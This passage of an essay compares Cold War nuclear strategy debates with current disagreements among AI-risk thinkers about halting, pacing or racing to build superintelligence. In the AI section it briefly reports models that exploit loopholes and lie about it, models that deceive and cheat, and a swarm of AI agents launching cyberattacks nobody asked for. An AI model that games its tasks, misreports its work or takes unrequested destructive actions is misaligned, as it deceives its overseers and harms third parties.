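The agencies were more cautious. They thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while developing a better one, but still wanted several hundred missiles. The agencies also counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a later history, finds that forecasts in the 1960s were instead too low, because analysts did not foresee how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.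 This doesn't vindicate the Gaither panel, since the later Soviet build-up was partly a response to the American one.

The effect of the missile gap on American forces is also less clear than it looks. The Joint Committee on Defense Production found that Eisenhower did not endorse the Gaither Report, and that the report had no immediate effect on strategic programmes apart from a slight rise in defence spending. Kennedy, who had campaigned partly on the missile gap, then obtained more money for many of the weapons the Gaither panel had wanted. By the early 1970s the United States had more than a thousand ICBMs in silos, and 41 submarines with sixteen missiles each.

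Kennedy approved part of this increase before September 1961, while officials still believed in the gap. But most of the missiles entered service after the agencies had abandoned the forecast that had seemed to require them. If fear of Soviet superiority had been the main cause, the programme should have shrunk when that fear eased. Still, the programme stayed well below what some officers wanted. The writer John Gresham links the head of the Strategic Air Command to a figure of 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times the number the country built.

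### How the purpose of a force sets its size

A small example shows why the forecasts mattered a lot to some doctrines and little to others. In it, a country wants 100 missiles to survive an attack. As before, each missile carries one warhead, and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo.

A country that wants 100 missiles left to retaliate with after an enemy attack needs 200 if it puts them in submarines and keeps half the submarines at sea, where the enemy cannot find them. That number stays the same however many missiles the enemy has. If the country puts its missiles in silos, and the enemy must fire two missiles to destroy each one, it needs 100 plus one for every two enemy missiles. If it aims instead to destroy all the enemy's missiles first, it needs two for each of them.

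| Soviet missiles | Retaliation from submarines | Retaliation from silos | Counterforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (within the 1961 estimate) | 200 | 110 | 40 |
| 200 (Air Force forecast for 1961) | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 700 (Air Force forecast for 1963) | 200 | 450 | 1,400 |

The column for silos shows how wanting safety could lead a planner to want more missiles. Even though he doesn't intend to strike first, the force he needs quadruples between the 1961 estimate and the Air Force's forecast for 1963. The requirement for counterforce rises thirty-five-fold. The requirement for submarines doesn't change, so a strategist worried about surprise attack could reasonably recommend better protection instead of more weapons.

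If both countries adopt a strategy of retaliation from silos, there is a limit to how many missiles they need, whereas counterforce has no such limit. Suppose each country wants 100 missiles to survive an attack and has 200. An attacker that fires all 200 destroys 100 and leaves the victim with the other 100, so neither country needs more.

Multiple-warhead missiles and missile defence could each remove the limit. If each missile carries ten warheads, an attacker could destroy an equal force in silos with a fifth of his own missiles, and building more silos on both sides would not help. If the enemy can shoot down half of the missiles fired at him, a country that wants 100 to arrive needs 200 to survive an attack, so it must double even its submarine force.

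### The arms-control school

Some nuclear strategists concluded that secure retaliatory forces could end the need to keep building weapons. In 1960 *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published an issue titled *Arms Control*. Schelling contributed an essay on how the two sides could stabilise their forces through reciprocal measures, and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm wrote one on unilateral disarmament. In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which became one of the field's founding texts. They wanted arms control to make war less likely and less violent, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it.

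Reducing the number of weapons was not one of these aims. Schelling and Halperin wrote that the most promising measures might reduce some forces and increase others. A country that replaced exposed bombers with missile submarines would be buying new weapons, but a surprise attack on it would become pointless, and it would have less reason to shoot first in a crisis. Once both sides had such forces, neither would have to respond every time the other added weapons. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, describes this position as minimal deterrence through a secure second strike. In practice, a strategist who held it could recommend building up to a certain point and then stopping.

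Arms controllers could be hostile to people who wanted deep cuts. Seymour Melman, a professor at Columbia University, argued in the early 1960s that the United States could already kill the Soviet population several times over. He calculated from Hiroshima, where a 20-kiloton bomb had killed about 100,000 people, that each kiloton would kill 5,000. He therefore proposed an immediate cut of two-fifths in the defence budget. The U.S. Naval Institute's essayist called the method vastly oversimplified and complained that Melman neglected targeting. Melman's critics had a good point, because bombers destroyed on the runway could not kill anyone. A RAND analyst attacked Melman at length in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Myth of Overkill* while working as a consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Wohlstetter had also advised the American delegation at a Geneva conference on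 reducing the risk of surprise attack.

One person could also change sides. Jerome Wiesner of MIT sat on the Gaither panel's steering committee in 1957. In 1960 he wrote on comprehensive arms limitation for *Daedalus*, and the 1966 essay associates him with the view that a minimum deterrent was enough.

The school's greatest success concerned missile defence. The Gaither panel had wanted to defend both American cities and American bombers against missiles. Arms controllers came to think this would be a mistake because, as the arithmetic above suggests, each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. An enemy might also think a defended country was preparing to attack and survive the reply. Several members of a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control took government posts, Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser, and American scientists made the case against missile defence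 to Soviet colleagues. In 1967 McNamara pressed the same case on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who objected that defensive weapons saved lives.

Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which tightly limited missile defences. In 1976 the United States closed its only missile defence site, at Grand Forks in North Dakota. The strategists' theory was only part of the reason for the treaty, because high costs and doubts about whether the systems would work also contributed. But strategists had developed a theoretical case against building a major weapon, and the governments largely agreed not to build it.

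Supporters of the theory could also use it to argue that existing weapons were unnecessary. In a 1971 text in the Congressional Record, Herbert Scoville, a former CIA and arms-control official, argued that preventing nuclear war mattered so much that every other purpose of strategic forces was insignificant. He argued that missile submarines could prevent it alone, because for the foreseeable future they were the only weapons that no first strike could destroy, and for some years they could overwhelm any defence the Soviet Union might build.

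### Why the competition continued

The treaty did not end the arms race. An interim agreement signed with it froze the number of missile launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each missile. A *Foreign Affairs* article from 1974, also in the Congressional Record, describes widespread dissatisfaction with the result. Some critics thought it immoral to leave each country's population hostage to the other's missiles, and others objected that the agreement conceded numerical superiority to the Soviet Union.

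This is a puzzle for anyone who thinks that secure second-strike forces remove the need for more weapons. The political scientist Brendan Green (not the Philip Green who criticised Kahn) examined it in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), using declassified American records from 1969 to 1979. He summarises his argument and answers three reviewers in a *Book Review Roundtable* introduced by Thomas Mahnken. He argues that if mutual assured destruction had worked as its theorists expected, crises should have become useless, arms races should have been a waste of money, and arms control should have been easy. He concludes that national leaders wanted to compete, and that narrower interests resisted competition more often than they pushed for it. The usual explanation is that generals, members of Congress and contractors forced an unwanted race on those leaders, but Green found little evidence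 that the defence industry had shaped the preferences of the executive and Congress.

He gives three reasons why leaders who understood mutual deterrence might still want better weapons:

- Both sides may think they are defending the status quo, as over Berlin, so each expects the other to back down.
- Technology can make a secure force vulnerable. American missiles became more accurate and American submarines quieter, and neither side could assume that a stalemate would last.
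- A government that wrongly believes it could win a war may take greater risks in a crisis and get its way. Each side therefore tries to influence what the other believes about the balance.

Scott Sagan, one of the reviewers, doubts that civilian leaders had so much control. In 1974 President Nixon approved a policy under which the United States could fight a limited nuclear war while sparing Soviet cities. Officials discovered in the 1980s that military planners had defined "city" in a way that meant a strike intended to spare the cities would have destroyed them all. Green accepts the facts but thinks they support his argument, since civilians had wanted the more elaborate war plans and the military had clung to a single all-out attack. He seems to be right about this example, but it is harder to see how civilians could have chosen a strategy in any useful sense if the armed forces were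 not carrying it out.

Sagan's other criticism is that theorists of mutual deterrence such as Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis never claimed that the government followed their advice. They told it to stop building weapons it did not need and complained that it wouldn't, which is nearly the opposite of what Raskin accused strategists of doing.

Other strategists did give reasons to continue. James Schlesinger, a former RAND analyst, was secretary of defense when Nixon approved the 1974 policy. Amadae traces Presidential Directive 59 of 1980 back to that policy. In the directive, Jimmy Carter, who had entered office hoping for much smaller arsenals, committed the United States to being able to fight and prevail in a long nuclear war. She notes that American war plans had included most of the relevant military targets since 1962, so the change was smaller than the public debate suggested.

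Amadae goes further, arguing that game theory made this outcome unavoidable. A strategist who models the contest as a prisoners' dilemma assumes that each side would rather dominate than live in peace, which favours superiority. She thinks Schelling's defence of mutual deterrence was therefore bound to fail. But Schelling used the same tools as the advocates of superiority and came to the opposite conclusion. Amadae herself writes that secure forces and the 1972 agreements had removed any trace of a prisoners' dilemma. It seems more likely that the strategists disagreed because they made different assumptions about Soviet aims and about how long a secure force would stay secure.

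### Which strategists the charge fits

The charge that nuclear strategy justified weapons fits counterforce best. RAND was still working on counterforce for the Air Force after the arms-control books had appeared, as the title of Hoffman, Averch and colleagues' *Counterforce and Damage-Limiting Capability in Central War, 1970* (1963) indicates. The doctrine flourished during the missile-gap years and again from 1974 to 1980. The charge also fits Paul Nitze, an official and adviser who helped write the Gaither Report. In passages that Jasen Castillo quotes in Mahnken's roundtable, Nitze called attacks on cities suicidal and argued that only superior forces would let the United States support its foreign policy and win a war if one came. The charge does not fit Schelling and Halperin, or the campaign against missile defence that ended in the 1972 treaty.

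It is harder to say whether McNamara favoured more weapons. Castillo sees McNamara's Pentagon as a problem for Brendan Green's theory, because McNamara seemed to lose interest in the arms race as the 1960s went on. Green replies that McNamara kept developing more accurate missiles with several warheads well into his tenure. But he concedes that McNamara gave up even more competitive policies and eventually adopted an approach to arms control that accepted mutual deterrence.

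Wohlstetter is the hardest case. He asked for protected forces and rejected matching Soviet weapons, which seems to limit what he recommended, but he also taught that the balance was delicate and that any technical advance might upset it. Sagan reports that American leaders in the 1970s had absorbed this idea, and Green's evidence suggests it was a reason to keep improving weapons after both countries had more than enough to destroy each other. Wohlstetter's argument supported a larger arsenal even if he did not recommend one, because officials who accepted it would always have another possible weakness to correct. The Joint Committee on Defense Production thought that fear of the other side's future superiority had worked in this way, "like a ratchet".

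## What AI risk reasoning recommends, and why its adherents divide

People who think AI could destroy humanity disagree about what to do almost as widely as nuclear strategists disagreed about how many weapons to buy. Some want governments to enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Others want to build it first, because they expect somebody to build it anyway. Most recommend some kind of restraint, but many recommend it only if everyone else holds back too, and their advice can be very different if others don't.

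### From the premises to restraint

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the fullest statements of the case for stopping. It begins with how companies make AI systems. Instead of writing a model's behaviour line by line, engineers use an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to say how the model will act in unfamiliar situations. Developers have also failed at easier versions of the problem. Users can still trick models into producing things the developers tried to prevent, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie about it.

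From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed soon, especially if AI takes over the research.
2. Nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its makers intend, and nobody is on course to find out in time.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill or permanently disempower everyone, so there would be no second attempt.
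4. Therefore nobody should build one until researchers have solved the problem.

The third premise sets AI apart from other technologies, which people usually make safer by learning from accidents. Scher and colleagues accept that a ban is usually a poor way to handle a dangerous technology, but they make an exception for AI because they think the first serious accident could leave no chance to learn from it.

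The argument does not require catastrophe to be likely. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

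But these premises establish only that building superintelligence is dangerous, not what one company or country should do if the others carry on. Philip Green noticed a similar gap in Herman Kahn's case for civil defence. To recommend a course of action, one also has to judge whether a general stop is possible and whether a careful builder would be much safer than a careless one. Most of the disagreement is about these two judgements.

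### An enforced halt

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", a line from their book quoted in The Decoder's *"If anyone builds it, everyone dies," researchers warn*. They call for an international agreement to prohibit it. Yudkowsky had proposed harsher terms in 2023 in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which called for shutting down all large computer clusters and training runs and setting a limit on computing power that would fall over time, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

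The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which proposes specific limits. It would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Anyone planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to report it in advance to a new international agency, which could monitor the run and order a pause. Governments would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities open to inspection.

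Scher and colleagues propose the same two thresholds. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so their agreement would forbid training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

Both proposals would also restrict research, because it lets developers reach the same level of ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed has been falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> a little over four years later, and the agreement lets anyone carry out runs below that size without approval. If research continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

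The halt would have to cover every country. By the same estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Scher and colleagues therefore want a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would sanction countries that refused to join and could disrupt their projects if sanctions failed. The draft treaty's notes compare the creation of a single superintelligence by a non-member to "a mass thermonuclear exchange" and say that others must treat it accordingly. So the strictest proposal for restraint also asks governments to be ready to act against those who refuse to stop, which could itself lead to war.

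Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement they propose would mean forgoing some of AI's benefits, end the American lead and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the AI race carries a greater risk of all-powerful government, because it could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

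### Pauses and conditional bans

The best-known call for a pause was an open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes its main demand, that all laboratories stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. Governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter gave a start date for the pause, but its six-month minimum was very short compared with the decades that MIRI has in mind.

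The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, sets no date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It does not cover other AI. Nor does it specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or which training runs would count as developing superintelligence. That vagueness probably helped it attract supporters who would disagree about the details of a treaty.

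Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty". Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

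The bill is stricter than MIRI's agreement in two ways. Its ban is permanent, whereas MIRI would lift its restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and governments had dealt with other dangers. The bill also defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. But an American law cannot stop a laboratory in another country, and the bill addresses that problem only by directing the government to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls.

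### Slowing down together

In July 2026 employees of the frontier labs warned in their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of that research, including technical methods and rules.

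The statement did not ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to have one later. The signatories' comments, copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), show that they disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while its competitors advanced. All three could sign because they thought the option of slowing down was worth having.

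Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. His plan has three steps:

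- Each company gives outside evaluators the same sort of continuing access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

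Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, and he thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can deceive and cheat, he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. Because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, they want to stop well before that point, even if it means having less to study.

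*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that rival company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's general direction on the day he published the essay. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know it was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that helped write them. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also asked the laboratories to set up a joint pacing arrangement immediately.

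Amodei limited how much of a slowdown he would support, arguing that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks there is more room to slow down than this suggests. The United States is only a few months ahead in research, but by his estimate it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He calculates that a leading American lab with three and a half times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could therefore give up some of its lead, spend the time on safety and security, and still keep up. The argument depends on China not acquiring many more chips in the meantime.

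### Building first, and racing

Amodei argued long before he called for a slowdown that a cautious company should take part in building AI, and he still does. In his view, not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has therefore sought a "middle way", trying to show that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals will compete with it on safety. This recommendation depends on the claim that, without Anthropic, others would still build the technology, but less carefully.

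Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to countries in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence by the end of the 2020s and took the difficulty of controlling it seriously. He concluded that the United States had to build it before China, because a comfortable lead would give the country time to be careful. Scher and colleagues class this as a strategy of racing ahead while slowing opponents, and put a 2024 essay by Amodei in the same category.

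Politicians can reach the same conclusion with little interest in the dangers of AI itself. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that the US could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters". His advice resembles Aschenbrenner's, but Bessent said only that losing would be terrible, while Aschenbrenner also had to explain how the winner would stay in control.

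In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why we should assume that a country's government will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh the country's industry, alliances and engineers. A national race makes sense only if AI is strong enough to decide the contest between states and remains under the control of whoever gets it first. People who are confident that AI will be that strong but doubt that it will remain under control have a poor reason to race, unless they also think that their rival would handle it much worse.

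### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the system. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them, and if it loses control, they may die along with everyone else. The rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a government that expects this will not rush to build superintelligence.

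"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that this arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, already describes the situation between the great powers. It also recommends that states keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. The proposal thus asks states not to bid for dominance, but otherwise encourages a good deal of building. This is close to the position of Schelling and Halperin, who cared more about a stable balance than about the number of weapons.

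Sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence in that it works only if data centres cannot survive an attack, whereas Wohlstetter wanted weapons that could. A government that buried its data centres or kept them secret would weaken the arrangement, much as missile defences would have weakened mutual deterrence. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, mentions that states could cooperate by building data centres that are open to attack if an agreement breaks down.

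Rivals would also need to know how far the other side had got, because a state that misjudged a foreign project's progress might attack it needlessly or too late. Progress in software is much harder to observe than a missile silo, and the Americans had trouble counting even Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

### How many favour restraint

Public statements lean heavily towards restraint. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists backed the 2023 pause letter, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The October 2025 statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported on it. The newsletter calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including religious leaders, five Nobel laureates, and public figures from the left and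 the right. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,324 signatures on 2 August 2026 (Willison, 2026). National racing and deterrence by sabotage have well-known advocates but no comparable petition.

These counts are weak evidence of how common each view is. People sign petitions when they want something to change, and those content for their company or country to keep building have little reason to sign. The October statement also appealed to people who were worried about jobs or civil liberties and may not expect extinction. The *Pacing the Frontier* list has the opposite limitation, because everyone on it worked on building AI. When it had 1,134 signatories, 533 were from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI.

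Surveys of expert opinion on policy are few and old. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from 2023, cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The question did not specify what would count as sufficient, and the experts did not have to say whether a laboratory should pause if its rivals continued.

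The enthusiasm for restraint is also fairly recent. At the end of 2022, Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* that when someone suggested slowing down, people in the AI safety community usually answered "of course not" and then avoided the subject. In her experience, they thought slowing down would require coordinating too many people. A comparison with nuclear strategists at that time would have shown many AI risk thinkers who feared the technology but few who campaigned to stop it.

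Even now, much of the support is conditional. According to the press release that counts the 2023 signatories, Hassabis would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. It is therefore fair to say that AI risk thinkers mostly recommend restraint for the world as a whole, but they agree much less on what a single company or government should do if it cannot count on others to hold back too.

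### Why one fear yields opposite advice

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left the company because he thought it and OpenAI were racing towards uncontrollable systems and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said nobody yet had a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed. Both men had signed *Pacing the Frontier* that summer.

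A simple model shows how such people can disagree without either side being confused. Suppose a careful company is deciding whether to build advanced AI and cares only about making a catastrophe less likely. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if it builds alongside others, *b* the risk if others build without it, and *c* the risk if nobody builds soon. Let *s* be the chance that its staying out leads everyone else to stop.

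If the company joins, the risk is *a*. If it stays out, the risk is *c* with probability *s*, and *b* the rest of the time. Joining looks safer when

*a* < *sc* + (1 − *s*)*b*

which, provided that *c* is smaller than *b*, is the same as

*s* < (*b* − *a*) / (*b* − *c*).

The numerator is how much the company reduces the risk by taking part, and the denominator is how much a general stop would reduce it. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones.

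| Assumptions | *a* | *b* | *c* | Joining looks safer if *s* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful company makes development safer | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| The same, but its joining speeds everyone up | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Carlsmith's example of two rival countries | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Care makes almost no difference | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Two colleagues might both think there is a 20 per cent chance that staying out would lead to a general stop, and accept the values of *b* and *c* in the first two rows. Both would then put the risk of staying out at about 0.20. One thinks that the company makes development safer, with a risk of 0.15, and so should want it to build. The other thinks that it also speeds up its competitors, raising the risk to 0.22, and so should want it to stop. They disagree only about the risk if the company builds, and that disagreement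 concerns competition between companies more than the nature of superintelligence.

The answer depends on how much a careful builder reduces the risk compared with a general stop. Greater fear alone doesn't change it: if all three risks in the first row doubled, the threshold would still be 0.43. Yudkowsky and Soares think that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will kill everyone, which makes *a* and *b* almost equal, as in the last row. On their view, even a 2 per cent chance of bringing about a stop is reason enough to stay out.

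Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, uses his example to correct a common description of the race as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by building no matter what the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes it this way. In Carlsmith's example, a country does better by rushing if its rival rushes, because the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if it wins and 60 per cent if it loses. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 per cent to 50, which probably outweighs the benefit of winning. Each country therefore wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and who will go after hares instead if they expect the others to leave.

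In a stag hunt, expectations can decide the outcome. If each government is sure the other will never stop, both will race, even though each would prefer to stop if the other did. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush ahead whatever anyone else does, in which case the situation isn't a stag hunt either.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts only the risk of catastrophe. Carlsmith's countries also care about who ends up in charge, and Amodei worries about authoritarian governments and about diseases that AI might cure. Someone who gives these concerns enough weight may want to build AI even when building it is more dangerous. Other people may refuse to take part even when joining in looks safer, because they think it is wrong to risk killing everyone themselves, whatever anyone else does.

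It also assumes that only staying out can bring about a general stop. A company at the frontier may be better placed to ask for one. Amodei's essay won the support of his main competitors within hours, and an outsider's probably would not have. But a company that depends on investors and customers has reasons to keep asking for a stop without ever stopping. There are also choices in between. Carlsmith points out that a company with a lead can use the extra time for safety work, while a company that drops out can still do safety research for everyone to use.

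The value of *s* depends on who is deciding. It is probably tiny for one engineer, small for one company and considerably larger for the US government. It also depends on what others decide. If ten companies each conclude that withdrawing alone would change nothing, all ten will build, even if they would all have welcomed a general stop.

Finally, the people who estimate *a* and *b* are often the ones who want to build. A founder who believes his company is more careful than its rivals will think joining is safer. Rival founders who believe the same about their own companies will reach the same conclusion, even though they can't all be more careful than the rest.

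## How fear of AI led people to found AI laboratories

DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each have a founder who has said that AI might destroy humanity. Critics often cite this as proof that warnings about AI backfire. In the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres finds it plausible that without the "doomers" there would be no race to build advanced AI.

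Investments, open letters and emails show that people who feared AI helped start these companies. It is less certain that fear motivated them, since most of them had other reasons too. It is harder still to say whether someone else would have built similar systems soon afterwards.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Institute

In 2006 Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. It was mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Thiel also gave money to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

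Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the summit in 2010, shortly before they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Salon reports that Hassabis followed Thiel home afterwards, asked him for money and got $1.85 million. Palladium calls Thiel DeepMind's first investor and says he met Hassabis at a Singularity Institute event.

Another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, who had made a fortune as a founding engineer of Skype. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that he doubted the danger from AI until he talked to Yudkowsky for four hours in March 2009. He invested in DeepMind in 2011. That August he told a conference in Copenhagen that an AI superior to humans would wipe them out, according to an attendee's blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). He later explained his investments by saying "I want to displace money that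 doesn't care".

In a 2011 interview with LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky had created, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* notes that he gave the interview a year after DeepMind began, so it is only indirect evidence of why he founded the company.

Legg had also been in touch with Yudkowsky's circle for much longer. He contributed to a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001. Its stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself. The circle was then spreading enthusiasm for AGI as well as fear of it. DeepMind's early history is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky's circle helped start the company, but weaker evidence that his warnings did.

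### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and in January 2015 the institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Palladium reports that Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher, signed an open letter there on the importance of AI safety. They founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others before the end of that year.

In 2015 Altman said that AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world", and wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

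Altman's private emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show how he got from this fear to a new laboratory. On 25 May 2015 he told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

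Altman's plan to start a laboratory came from his fear of AI, but it also depended on his believing that nobody could prevent AI and that Google was the wrong company to build it. Someone who shared his fear but thought governments could stop the work would have had no reason to start a laboratory.

Musk's emails are as much about Google's power as about extinction, and people can object to a monopoly without having read about superintelligence. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he said he and his colleagues had created OpenAI to approach AI with caution and to keep any one company or person from controlling it.

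One attempt to prevent such a rivalry failed. According to Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, DeepMind arranged a private meeting on AI safety in 2015, partly to keep potential rivals on its side. Hassabis let Musk host it, and Musk listened to the presentations and then helped start a competitor.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, received a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI was already more than a year old, though critics often list the grant among its causes. OpenAI says it raised less than $45 million from Musk as a non-profit and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). If the $90 million includes Open Philanthropy's money, the grant was a little over a fifth of all donations. That was substantial for a young laboratory, but tiny compared with the $13 billion that Salon reports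 OpenAI later received from Microsoft.

### Anthropic and xAI

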